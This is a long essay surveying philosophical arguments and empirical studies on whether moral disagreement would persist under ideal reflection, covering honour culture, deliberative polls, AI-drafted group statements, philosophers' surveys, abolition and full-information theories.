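Shweder and his colleagues asked people in Bhubaneswar and Hyde Park about a widow who eats fish several times a week. Hindu respondents in Bhubaneswar considered this a serious wrong, but the Americans saw nothing wrong with it. The two groups seem to have different values, because the widow does not appear to harm anyone.

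Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in 1987 that the Hindu respondents believed in harms that the Americans could not see. People in Bhubaneswar thought fish would arouse the widow's sexual appetite, and that acting on it would offend her dead husband's spirit. On this reading, both groups condemn harming others and disagree only about whether the widow harms anyone by eating fish.

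This explanation probably accounts for part of the difference, but the belief about the spirit is partly moral. The husband has grounds for offence only if his widow still owes him fidelity, and an American who came to believe in spirits might deny that she does. People may also condemn an act first and look for a harm afterwards, as many did when Haidt asked them about the brother and sister. To tell whether the belief about fish is the reason people in Bhubaneswar condemn the widow, researchers would need to know whether they still condemn her once they have stopped believing that fish has these effects.

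### Honour in the American South

Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen (1996) studied a disagreement between people who share a country, a language and much of their religion. They argued that many white southerners belong to a culture of honour, in which a man has to answer an insult with violence or lose his reputation for strength. Such cultures tend to develop among herders, whose animals are easy to steal, in places where the state does little to stop thieves. Herders from remote parts of Britain settled much of the South. Their descendants mostly do other work and have police to protect them, but Nisbett and Cohen found that the old attitudes survived.

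In surveys, white southerners were more likely than white northerners to call a violent response to an affront "extremely justified", and to say that a man who did not respond violently was "not much of a man". White southern men were also more likely than other white men to be involved in killings that grew out of arguments, but not in killings during robberies and other felonies.

Nisbett and Cohen also sent hundreds of employers letters from an invented job applicant, a hardworking 27-year-old with one conviction. In one version, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic than northern ones to the man who had killed, but the two regions did not differ over the car thief. One southern employer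 called the killing "just an unfortunate incident" and invited the applicant to stop by.

In a laboratory experiment, an assistant bumped into some of the white male students in a corridor and swore at them. The students had already given a saliva sample, supposedly for a study of blood sugar, and gave another a few minutes later. Cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose by about 85 per cent in the insulted southerners, about 35 per cent in the insulted northerners, and about 40 per cent in students from both regions who were not insulted. Testosterone rose by about 14 per cent in the insulted southerners and 5 per cent in the insulted northerners.

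Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that none of the usual ways of explaining away a moral disagreement fits this case. Southerners no longer live in the conditions that produced the honour code. They gain nothing obvious from being quick to fight, and they seem willing to apply the code to strangers, as the employers did. There is no evidence that they reason worse than northerners. Both groups presumably agree that the applicant's rival had humiliated him and that the assistant's word was an insult.

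But other facts matter too. A southerner may believe that a man who lets an insult pass will soon face worse, while a northerner may believe that the matter will end there. If so, they could hold the same values and disagree about what happens to people who walk away. In some southern towns the southerner's belief may be true, because the neighbours share the code, and then the two regions would differ in their circumstances after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts that southerners might change their minds if they became vividly aware of how much violence the code causes. But they might instead decide that honour is worth the violence, and Doris and his colleagues think realists have the burden of showing that they wouldn't.

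Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser (2010) object that the data show only that northerners disapprove of such violence more strongly, not that the two groups really disagree. This objection applies particularly to the letters and saliva samples, since an employer can forgive a killing he considers wrong, and a man can be furious without thinking it permissible to hit anyone. The survey answers are better evidence of disagreement. Besides, people who differ only in how strongly they disapprove of something can still reach opposite verdicts when there are considerations in its favor, as the manager and her cousin did.

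### Framing an innocent man

Doris and Plakias also cited an unpublished study by Peng and colleagues, which Fitzpatrick describes in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (2014). Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. The authorities do not know who did it. Unless they punish someone at once, the townspeople will riot and kill many people, so the authorities frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say that this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say that it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment.

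This study improves on the others because the researchers also asked participants about the facts. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether the innocent man would suffer or whether the riots would have caused suffering. Neither group had anything to gain, because the town was imaginary.

Fitzpatrick points out that the answers also show some agreement. The Chinese students blamed somebody for what happened to the innocent man, so they apparently thought he had been wronged. Both groups may value individual liberty and social harmony but differ over how to trade one against the other. That difference is less troubling for a realist who expects people to share basic values but not every application of them. But it would still count as fundamental disagreement if the groups made different trade-offs even when they had the same information.

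The study does not show that the students would still disagree if they agreed on all the facts. They agreed about suffering, but they may have differed on whether the lie would come out, or whether a town that rioted once would riot again whenever it wanted a culprit. An American who imagined these consequences and a Chinese student who did not would have been judging different situations. The data are also unpublished, which makes the result hard to check.

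### Acts and omissions among the Maya

Fraser and Hauser thought they had a stronger case in Hauser's study with Linda Abarbanell in Chiapas, Mexico. Many people think it worse to cause a harm by acting than to let the same harm happen. Abarbanell and Hauser found that rural Maya did not judge harmful acts worse than harmful omissions, though nearby urban Maya and Western internet users did.

The difference concerns a general principle rather than one custom, so a single mistaken belief about fish or spirits is unlikely to explain it. Doris and colleagues, who reject Fraser and Hauser's reading of the southern data, call the difference a compelling example of systematic cultural difference. They put the differences Barrett's team found over intentions in the same category.

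Different circumstances are a more promising explanation. In a small community whose members depend on one another, people may have a standing duty to help, which they break as surely by letting a neighbour come to harm as by causing the harm. The contrast with the urban Maya fits this explanation, since they share much of the rural Maya's cultural background but live differently. Researchers could test it by asking each group to judge omissions both among people who depend on each other and among strangers. If rural and urban Maya agreed about both, they would be following the same conditional rule. If they still disagreed, the case for a fundamental difference would be considerably stronger than any of the others.

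### Why realism might survive these cases

Fitzpatrick thinks all these studies may be testing the wrong thing. He relies on Sripada and Stich's account of norms, although Stich is one of the philosophers he argues against. On that account, the southern employer and the Chinese student were probably reacting automatically, using norms they had absorbed without noticing. Realists predict agreement only among people who have examined such reactions, and many realists think the right way to do this is to seek reflective equilibrium among one's beliefs. Disagreement among people who have never examined their reactions does not refute the prediction.

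He does not claim that the disagreements would disappear. His argument also weakens the evidence for realism, because people who agree may also have inherited the same norms without examining them. Smith's appeal to existing agreement faces this problem.

Stich expects reflection to leave people close to where they started because it only tidies up the norms they inherited. Fitzpatrick answers that coherent beliefs should support and explain each other as well as avoid contradiction, and should fit what is known about people and societies. A defender of honour would therefore need a good account of why an insult justifies a blow. Michael DePaul would also require people to seek out experiences that might change their minds, including the company of those who disagree with them. Fitzpatrick concludes that nobody can tell whether he or Stich is right until philosophers describe the method of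 reflection in more detail.

*The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a University of Notre Dame dissertation, replies that the method probably does not produce the agreement this defence needs. It adds that if people would agree only under idealised conditions, the defence fails to preserve the access to moral facts that these realists want. This second point is serious, because it hardly helps an actual southerner and northerner if idealised versions of themselves would know who was right.

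Enoch argues that continuing disagreement among careful, informed people would not refute moral realism. He imagines that John and Joan, both intelligent and sober, carefully do the same long calculation and get different results. We would conclude that at least one of them had made a mistake, even if we could not find it, because we already believe that the calculation has one correct answer. Similarly, if Dan and Dana disagree about whether the state should criminalise certain drugs, a realist can take the disagreement itself as evidence that one of them has made a mistake. Anyone who insists that neither is at fault is assuming that realism is false.

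The comparison is only partly convincing. As Enoch acknowledges, people who check a calculation together usually find the error, which gives us a reason to trust that there is one. But people who revisit an argument about drugs often keep their original views. Enoch grants that apparently faultless disagreement has some weight for someone undecided about realism, and that the realist must explain why it looks faultless. His main argument for realism is a separate one, about what we have to assume when we deliberate.

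Even if Enoch is right, people might never share norms. He finds it highly implausible that careful use of reflective equilibrium would end all moral disagreement, or that a Nazi would join the human rights community after a lesson on the physiology of pain. His kind of realism is compatible with lasting disagreement because, unlike Smith's 1994 theory, it doesn't define moral truth by what people would agree on.

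### What a better test would measure

No field study can observe fully informed people, because none exist. A critic can answer any report of disagreement by naming a fact the researchers did not ask about. If researchers relax the ideal so that real people can meet it, they are more likely to find disagreement, but the critic can then say the conditions fell short of the ideal.

Philosophers have not settled what counts as ideal reflection, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement, it is premature to estimate with confidence how much disagreement is fundamental until there is a clear list of what counts as a shortcoming. If strong emotion is on the list, for example, the angry southerner is in a poor position to judge an insult. It is also unclear how much dissent convergence allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral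 Psychology* suggests that convergence need not be unanimous but should leave only minimal dissent.

Researchers could still measure how much of a disagreement goes away as people's information improves. They would begin by asking the same people for their verdict and for their beliefs about the consequences. Suppose that 65 per cent of people in a southern town and 35 per cent in a northern one approve of hitting a man who insults you. In the southern town, 80 per cent believe that a man who walks away will face worse attacks, compared with 20 per cent in the northern town. If 75 per cent of believers and 25 per cent of non-believers approve in both places, the belief accounts for the whole gap:

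- southern town: 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 65 per cent
- northern town: 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 25 = 35 per cent

If southerners who held the belief approved much more often than northerners who held it, something else would have to explain the remaining difference between the towns. But even if the two groups approved equally often, that would not show that the belief caused their approval, since people who already approve of hitting back may adopt a belief that justifies it. Researchers would therefore have to give people in both towns good evidence about what happens to men who walk away, check that they had accepted it, and ask again whether they approve of hitting back.

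Researchers would also learn more by asking students about trade-offs than by asking whether an act is right. For the innocent man, they could ask how many deaths the riot would have to cause before framing him became acceptable. One student might say ten, another ten thousand, and a third that no number would be enough. Researchers could repeat the question after the students had learned more, heard the other side's reasons and had time to think, to see whether their answers moved closer together. If the answers were still far apart when further information stopped changing them, the remaining gap would be the best available evidence of fundamental disagreement.

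## What learning, argument and time do to moral disagreement

Nobody is fully informed, but people have reflected under better conditions than usual. Some have spent a weekend discussing politics with their opponents, and others have spent their careers on moral philosophy. Whole countries have also changed their minds about slavery.

### A weekend with the other side

In September 2019, 526 American voters met in Dallas for America in One Room, a deliberative poll on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefings, talk in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with each other. They then answer the same questions again in confidence. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues compared these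 voters with 844 others who answered the questions but did not attend.

Republicans and Democrats began far apart on 26 of the 47 proposals, with many of them at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 10. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' average positions were closer on 22 of the 26, and the researchers count 19 of these shifts as statistically significant. The control group hardly changed.

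Most of the disagreement remained, however. According to the published figures, the average gap between the parties on the 26 proposals fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0. On refugees and the minimum wage, one party moved a long way towards the other, which became firmer in its original view. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while Democratic opposition rose from 58 to 75 per cent. Democratic support for a minimum wage of $15 an hour fell from 82 to 59 per cent, while Republican opposition rose from 63 to 71 per cent. This looks more like a response to arguments than a compromise between the two sides.

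The questionnaire asked about policies, so it does not show whether anyone's values changed. Democrats who turned against the $15 minimum had heard the argument that a single national wage does not account for local differences, and they may have cared about low-paid workers as much as before. Republicans who became more willing to admit refugees may have learned something about refugees or come to care more about them.

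Information alone was probably not responsible, because Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier polls, people who received only the information changed their views little or not at all. Discussion may have helped participants imagine other people's lives, since many in Dallas had relatives or acquaintances in the country illegally. But the effect of discussion depends on who takes part. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme as they talk, because they hear mostly arguments for what they already believe.

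The changes also faded. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) scored participants' policy views from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen back to 4.01 ten months later. Compared with the control group, the effect on policy views seems to have disappeared by then. Yet shortly before the 2020 election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with about 4 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement.

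If participants returned to their earlier views because they had forgotten what they learned, their return is weak evidence about ideal reflection, since an ideally informed person would not forget. It would be stronger evidence if they remembered the arguments but no longer found them convincing. The surveys do not distinguish between these possibilities.

A smaller poll in Pennsylvania in June 2025 also moved some party members towards the other side. It had 175 participants, according to Helena, the non-profit organisation that convened it (*America in One Room*). Democrats' support for requiring voters to show photo identification obtained with proof of citizenship rose from less than half to 57 per cent, according to Votebeat (2025).

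All these participants lived under the same government and mostly shared a language. A Semai and a Yanomamö would start with much less in common, and a weekend would hardly be enough for them to learn how the other lives.

### Agreeing on a statement

People can also agree on a statement without agreeing on much else. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system of language models that drafts statements for a group to endorse. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

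Participants in Britain, usually in groups of five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to pick a winner, much as in a ranked-choice election, and revised the statement after members criticised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

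The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, which roughly equals one person switching from the minority to the majority in every five discussions. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not move closer.

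In 60 per cent of rounds, participants reported that their view had not changed. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had first written. Someone who opposes votes at 16 could endorse a statement that young people deserve a voice and need better civic education. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, as a form of "settled disagreement". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a recurring criticism of such systems, that endorsement alone does not show that people deliberated well.

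The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. On five of nine questions, they found some evidence that separate groups had moved in the same direction, which suggests that the groups found similar reasons persuasive. These shifts did not always increase agreement. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, which left the assembly more evenly divided. Agreement did increase on reducing the number of people in prison, where support rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change.

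Later experiments also found that opinions move, but the reasons are not clear. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy with one of six language models, and their average changes in opinion tended to resemble those in earlier deliberative polls. The participants were not in groups, so group pressure cannot explain the resemblance. However, the six models had nearly identical effects, and a slant they all shared could have contributed. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that the most extreme opinions in each group moved closer together in all three versions of its experiment. According to the paper, people who change their opinions after reflection may have weighed other perspectives or been undesirably steered by the AI.

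These discussions were even further from ideal reflection than the weekend in Dallas. A round with the Habermas Machine took about 15 minutes, and the system did not check facts. Even the citizens' assembly heard no expert testimony.

### What philosophers agree on

Moral philosophers have had much more time. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers, mainly people who work or publish in English, which theory of ethics they accepted or leaned towards. About 37 per cent chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character. About 32 per cent chose deontology, which starts from duties, and about 31 per cent chose consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. (Respondents could choose more than one.)

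If long reflection led people to a single theory, we might expect a clearer favourite by now. Parfit would reply that philosophers who disagree about theories may still agree about what to do. Responses to the trolley cases in the same survey give him some support, since 63 per cent favoured turning the trolley and 13 per cent opposed it, while 56 per cent opposed pushing the man and 22 per cent favoured it. But people without philosophical training rank the two cases in the same way, so philosophers may have held these judgments before they studied philosophy.

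Training does not seem to protect philosophers from at least one kind of error. People tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly if they have just considered pushing someone in front of it, even though the order of the cases has no bearing on whether either act is wrong. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that this effect was about as large in professional philosophers as in other people. The order even influenced which general principles philosophers later endorsed. In a second study, published in 2015, making participants pause to think about different versions of the case did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had already held a stable opinion.

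An optimist can use this finding to explain why philosophers disagree. If the order of cases can influence an expert's principles, some disputes may come from what each person happened to read first, and ideal reasoners would correct for that. But nobody has shown that reading order explains the split between the three theories. The finding also makes philosophers' agreement less impressive, because it suggests that years of study have not brought them very close to ideal reasoning.

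Philosophers are an odd sample in other ways. They publish about hard cases and seldom about easy ones, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun, and they can make a reputation by defending a position that others reject. Both practices probably make them look more divided than they are. They are also better trained in argument than in the facts of other people's lives, and ideal reflection would include those facts.

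### Did argument end slavery?

Slavery is probably the optimists' best example, because a disagreement that once seemed permanent has nearly ended. Hassan quotes the philosopher David Brink, who observes that when people have changed their minds about such practices after informed reflection, they have almost always moved from approval to disapproval. If their views had just drifted, we would expect more of them to have moved the other way.

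Agreement supports Smith's optimism about moral argument only if people reached it by meeting a sound argument, recognising that it was sound and changing their view for that reason. Hassan lists other ways people can come to agree. In a 1936 experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that only appeared to move. Their descriptions of the movement differed widely at first, but became more alike when they had to give them in front of a group. Under Islamic rule from the seventh century onwards, non-Muslims paid a special tax, which gave them a financial reason to adopt their rulers' outlook. Their descendants could then grow up sincerely believing in it. People sometimes also want agreement for its own sake, just as a football team needs matching shirts but can use any colour.

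Such causes do not easily explain why opinion in many countries moved in the same direction, so Hassan turns to broader accounts of how norms spread. Nichols, for example, thinks that norms which fit common human emotions are more likely to survive, and Nietzsche thought that equality appealed to the weak because it protected them from the strong. Hassan does not claim to know which account is right. He shows that convergence need not come from discovering moral truths, but he does not show that argument contributed little to it.

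His objection also counts more against moral realism than against the expectation that people would agree. If norms against cruelty spread because nearly everyone can feel pity, people who reflected carefully might well come to share those norms, whether or not there is any moral truth.

The history of abolition is mixed evidence that argument changes people's moral views. In 1792, several hundred thousand people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade. Most of them had little to gain from ending it, so moral argument probably persuaded many. But many other countries abolished the trade, or slavery itself, under pressure from Britain, and in the United States abolition took a civil war. The spread of laws against slavery is therefore poor evidence of how many slave owners changed their minds. Almost everyone now condemns slavery, partly because they learned to as children, before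 they could examine the view. But very few adults who do examine it come to approve of slavery.

Slave owners profited from slavery, and many defended it with false beliefs about the people they enslaved. Ideal reflection would remove such beliefs and reduce the influence of profit. Even if argument was the main cause of abolition, abolition would only show that reflection can end disagreements caused by self-interest and false beliefs. It would be much weaker evidence that reflection can end disputes like Wong's example, in which informed people with nothing to gain rank freedom and duty to parents differently.

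### Other reasons why values converge

Opinion in much of the world has moved towards liberal and democratic values on several issues, including slavery. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, gives three explanations for this shift that do not depend on people reasoning their way to better views.

The first explanation is that liberal values spread in one large wave, but other values could easily have spread instead. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. The second is that modern economies favour liberal and egalitarian views, perhaps because societies that hold them grow richer. The third is that countries face pressure to conform, because those with similar values find it easier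 to trade and to avoid war.

The Mormon Church illustrates how pressure can change sincere beliefs. Polygamy was a defining practice of the nineteenth-century church, and the federal government pressed the church hard to abolish it. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation that Mormons should give it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A survey would find that they agree with other Americans, but it would not show that either side had persuaded the other.

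These explanations have different implications for reflection. If liberal values spread by historical luck, people with a different past might reflect just as carefully and reach other conclusions. If they spread because of economic conditions, people everywhere might accept a conditional norm, for example that a society should allow more individual freedom once its members depend less on their relatives. If people conformed under pressure, some disagreement might return when the pressure ended, though the Mormon case suggests that it often would not.

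Moorhouse and MacAskill add that modern people naturally see the change as progress, because they judge it by modern values. They also point out that many past reforms happened because the people wronged protested and organised, which chickens on factory farms cannot do. If moral agreement depended on hearing from victims, it may not extend to questions about victims who cannot speak.

### Are the world's values converging?

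The claim that values are converging at all is open to dispute. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the World Values Survey, a long-running set of national surveys, as evidence that societies generally shift towards secular values and self-expression as they industrialise and then move beyond industry. They also note that most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic. This shows that democracy is respectable, but governments that only pretend to be democratic have hardly accepted democratic values.

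Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev used the same surveys in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) but reached a different conclusion. They analysed answers from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that national values had moved further apart. The divergence was sharpest for tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. However, the values of neighbouring countries had become more alike.

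Both findings could be correct. Suppose acceptance of divorce rises from 40 to 80 per cent in one country and from 30 to 45 per cent in another. Both have become more liberal, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 35. If the second country is only changing more slowly, the gap may close later. But the growing similarity between neighbours suggests that people are also influenced by the societies around them, and several regions could each settle on values of their own.

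The surveys do not measure ideal reflection, but schooling and access to information improved greatly in most of the world over those forty years. If these improvements were enough to produce agreement, the surveys should show some sign of it by now.

### How much better would reflection have to be?

An optimist can reply that real deliberation is too short, biased and badly informed to tell us much about ideal reflection. Fishkin and colleagues say ordinary political discussion is poor because one voter among millions has little reason to study an issue, and because people mostly talk to those who already agree with them and choose news that suits them. Lasting disagreement is unsurprising under such conditions.

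This is a reasonable reply, but it implies that people should agree more as conditions improve. The weekend in Dallas fits that prediction, at least for a while. The split among philosophers fits it less well, although philosophers' advantage over most people is mainly in argument, not in experience of how others live.

We also can't tell from one weekend how far the gap between the parties would eventually close. It shrank by a little under a quarter. If every further weekend removed the same share of what was left, the parties would be less than half a point apart after eight weekends. But if the first weekend had already cleared up most of the misunderstandings, the gap would stay close to three points however long they talked. Researchers could find out by bringing the same people back several times.

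## Whether ideal reflection has a single outcome

Repeated weekends in Dallas would show which views those discussions tended toward, but not that every good way of reflecting leads to the same conclusions. Even one person might come to want different things depending on what she learned first or how she chose to think about it. There would then be no single answer to what she would want after ideal reflection, and it would be even harder to say what everyone would agree on.

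### Whether one mind could hold all the facts

Full-information theories of well-being hold, roughly, that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in imagination as well as intellect, her situation and the lives open to her. These theories are about a person's own good, not right and wrong, but the imagined adviser, an ideally informed version of the person, closely resembles the thinkers in Lewis's and Smith's definitions. In the mid-1990s, Sobel and Connie Rosati both doubted that such an adviser was possible.

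Sobel's 1994 objection starts from the claim that people can learn some things about a life only by living it. The adviser would therefore have to live all the lives she compares. *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of the argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes two ways she could do this. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all. But someone who remembered being a general and a nun would not experience a fisherman's life as a fisherman who has known nothing else does. Or she could forget each life before starting the next, but then her judgments from inside the different lives might conflict, and she would have no neutral position from which to choose between them.

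Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices that would turn us into different people, such as the choice between a religious and a secular life. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) contrasts such choices with deciding between licorice and peach ice cream, which doesn't change our tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness means choosing whether to develop or stifle the feelings needed to appreciate the first. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would need such a changeable character that she might have no preference of her own.

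Norlin points out that Rosati does not prove such an adviser is impossible. He adds that her objections apply only if the adviser must know everything about the options, not if she needs to know only as much as the person is capable of knowing. Gwern makes a similar reply to Sobel, whose argument seems to require an adviser who never makes a mistake. Gwern also collects replies from philosophers, including Stephen Campbell and Anton Tupa. Campbell would let the adviser compare lives two at a time and settle for a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Tupa thinks the adviser could judge a life from facts about it, without adopting the point of view of the person living it.

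These replies probably save the idea of a well-informed adviser, but they make it less likely that there is only one. If the adviser can know less than everything, someone has to decide what to leave out, and two advisers who lack different knowledge might rank the same lives differently. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's view that the limitations the theory removes fundamentally shape how we value things. If that is right, an adviser without them might be too unlike the person to speak for her.

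Rosati also raises this problem of authority. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. Her adviser would have to feel the friends' discomfort to understand it, but if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants. Rosati concludes that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), Loeb explains the appeal of such a connection by asking why anyone would take an interest in their own good without it.

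Sarch (2010) disagrees, arguing that none of Rosati's five arguments for the connection succeeds. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies to Rosati by counting personal ideals among a person's motivations. The blunt woman might then have a reason to listen to her ideal self if she already wishes she were kinder. But someone without that wish could learn what her ideal self wants and remain unmoved. Two enemies could therefore keep fighting even if their ideal selves agreed.

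### What to learn first, and who decides

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines ideal reflection itself in his 2021 essay "On the limits of idealized values", which Moorhouse and MacAskill cite. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. He might call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but he would call it insight afterwards. If full information includes having read the novel, his ideal self may be an egoist, but the altruist can reasonably ask why he should trust that self.

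Carlsmith also thinks the order of a person's experiences might affect the moral views they end up with, even if they eventually had all of them. Suppose one of the well-fed villagers sees the hungry band leave an old woman in the snow, and only later learns how little food it had. Another villager learns about the food first. Both then know the same facts and have much the same memories, but the first may always see the act as cruelty with an excuse, and the second as a sad necessity. The philosophers who judged the trolley cases differently depending on which they read first show that order can matter in practice, though that effect may be a simple mistake.

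To call an order effect a mistake, we need some idea of what the person should have concluded. *Against utilitarianism* quotes a comparison by Enoch that explains why some theories can provide this more easily than others. We keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to track the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Similarly, a realist can say the better order is the one more likely to lead to the truth, even if nobody knows which order that is. People who think ideal reflection makes its own conclusions correct need some other reason to prefer one order.

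Philosophers could look for a procedure for reflection that is best for everyone, whatever each person thinks of it. Carlsmith considers full information the most attractive candidate. But if people cannot learn from facts what to want for its own sake, they cannot learn it from all the facts either, so a person torn between loyalty and fairness would still be torn. Philosophers could add calmness or empathy to the procedure, but choosing those traits already involves judging what is valuable.

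They could instead let each person reflect in the way she actually prefers. Yet people are often undecided about how to reflect, just as they are about what to value, and some prefer methods that would protect their present beliefs from any challenge. Appealing to the method people would choose if they were wiser means using their idealised preferences to decide how to idealise them, which Carlsmith compares to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. Requiring people to approve of the method after using it does not help much, since someone who has been thoroughly brainwashed may approve of the brainwashing.

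Carlsmith sees some limits on where reflection could lead. He expects none of his remotely plausible ideal selves to devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, however much they differ about other things. A person's ideal selves might therefore agree on some matters even if no procedure for reflection is uniquely correct. He adds that the person could still reject what those selves agreed on. One of his friends was distressed to think that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, and Carlsmith replies that the friend could refuse to follow such a self.

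### An ideally coherent Caligula

Even if each person's reflection had only one possible outcome, that outcome might differ from person to person. A relativist can accept that everyone would have all the facts and still expect them to want different things, though Norlin notes that we tend to picture full information as a climb to a viewpoint from which things look the same to everyone.

Allan Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. We can suppose that he knows exactly what his victims feel, makes no mistakes about how to hurt them and has no desire that conflicts with hurting them. Greene's Moral Twin Earth describes a whole society of such people. If they are possible, perfect information and consistency do not guarantee even a shared norm against torture.

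Smith's 1994 theory required that rational people's desires converge, because he grants that people can pass his other tests of rationality and still want very different things. Caligula could pass those tests, since his desire to make others suffer applies to everyone, his other aims serve it, and imagining his victims' pain delights him. Without convergence, Smith thought, a person's desires would depend on what they happened to want at the start, and would be too arbitrary to justify anything.

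Sobel doubts that this kind of arbitrariness matters. A person could be fully rational and not like chocolate ice cream, but someone who does like it has a reason to choose it. Sobel sees nothing confused in the idea that all reasons are like this. The example is convincing for ice cream, but he admits that this view of reasons probably cannot provide moral reasons that apply to every rational agent, so we could not use it to tell Caligula that he has a reason to stop.

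Sobel also shows why it matters what people agree on. Caligula and his victims could agree about what he has reason to do, given his desires, while wanting opposite things. It also matters how specific the agreement is. Two people who both want to hear the Rolling Stones' album *Exile on Main Street* very loud agree on much more than two people who just want to hear some music. Perhaps all rational agents want to live a good life, but this would tell us very little. Anyone who predicts convergence should therefore say in advance how specific it will be. Otherwise they can answer every example of disagreement by describing people's aims more vaguely.

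Rationalists, who think that reason itself requires us to be moral, have tried to show that Caligula is making a mistake. Christine Korsgaard, whose work Gibbard was discussing, argues that people who act for reasons must value their own humanity, and that this commits them to valuing it in others. But it is not obvious that Caligula would contradict himself by valuing only his own.

Smith's recent answer starts from a case that Caligula cannot easily deny, in which someone sets out to discover whether they can know anything just by thinking. They attend to the question and realise that they exist. They have then satisfied a desire and learned something about the world, so they are already an agent, whether or not they care about being one. Smith combines this with his claim that an ideal agent wants others to be able to use the same capacities, and concludes that everyone who can reflect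 is subject to moral requirements.

Caligula can accept the first step, since he is an agent and apparently a successful one. He would reject the claim that a good agent must also want other people to succeed. Smith's point that a tyrant's power is fragile gives Caligula a reason to be careful, but apparently not to be kind.

Even if a coherent Caligula is possible, he makes little difference to whether people could come to share norms. Few people want what he wants, and near-universal agreement allows for a few exceptions. Less extreme differences matter more because many people are on each side. Wong's two societies, for example, could both be perfectly consistent.

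### Agreement on the best future

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in their essay for Forethought that people are unlikely to converge, whether or not moral realism is true. Their standard for convergence is demanding, since it requires most people with power to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and to be strongly motivated to bring it about.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think people's moral beliefs are more likely to agree if realism is true, because there is then something to discover. But they expect the correct view to seem very strange to most people and to require things those people do not want. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to learn a truth that would require sacrifices. If it does not, they may learn the truth and ignore it, just as some people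 believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

Someone choosing a birthday present for their partner might likewise suspect that years of moral reflection would persuade them to spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present. People could therefore agree on the moral truth without sharing norms, because they might not live by it. However, the truth about the best possible future is more likely to seem alien than the truth about theft or lying.

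If moral realism is false, people have no independent moral truth to discover. Most of them might still converge if there were one correct way to reflect. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people who reject objective moral truth have any reason to accept an objectively correct method. If people reflect in whatever way they prefer, they have to decide how to weigh intuitions against simple principles, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to move from their present views.

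People reflecting on their values have many choices to make. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what happiness is and which experiences contain the most of it, including experiences nobody has had yet. People who didn't become utilitarians would have to decide whether anything matters besides well-being, how to trade one good against another, and whether each addition to a good is worth less than the last. Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are far too weak to settle all these questions. They compare reaching the same answers to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

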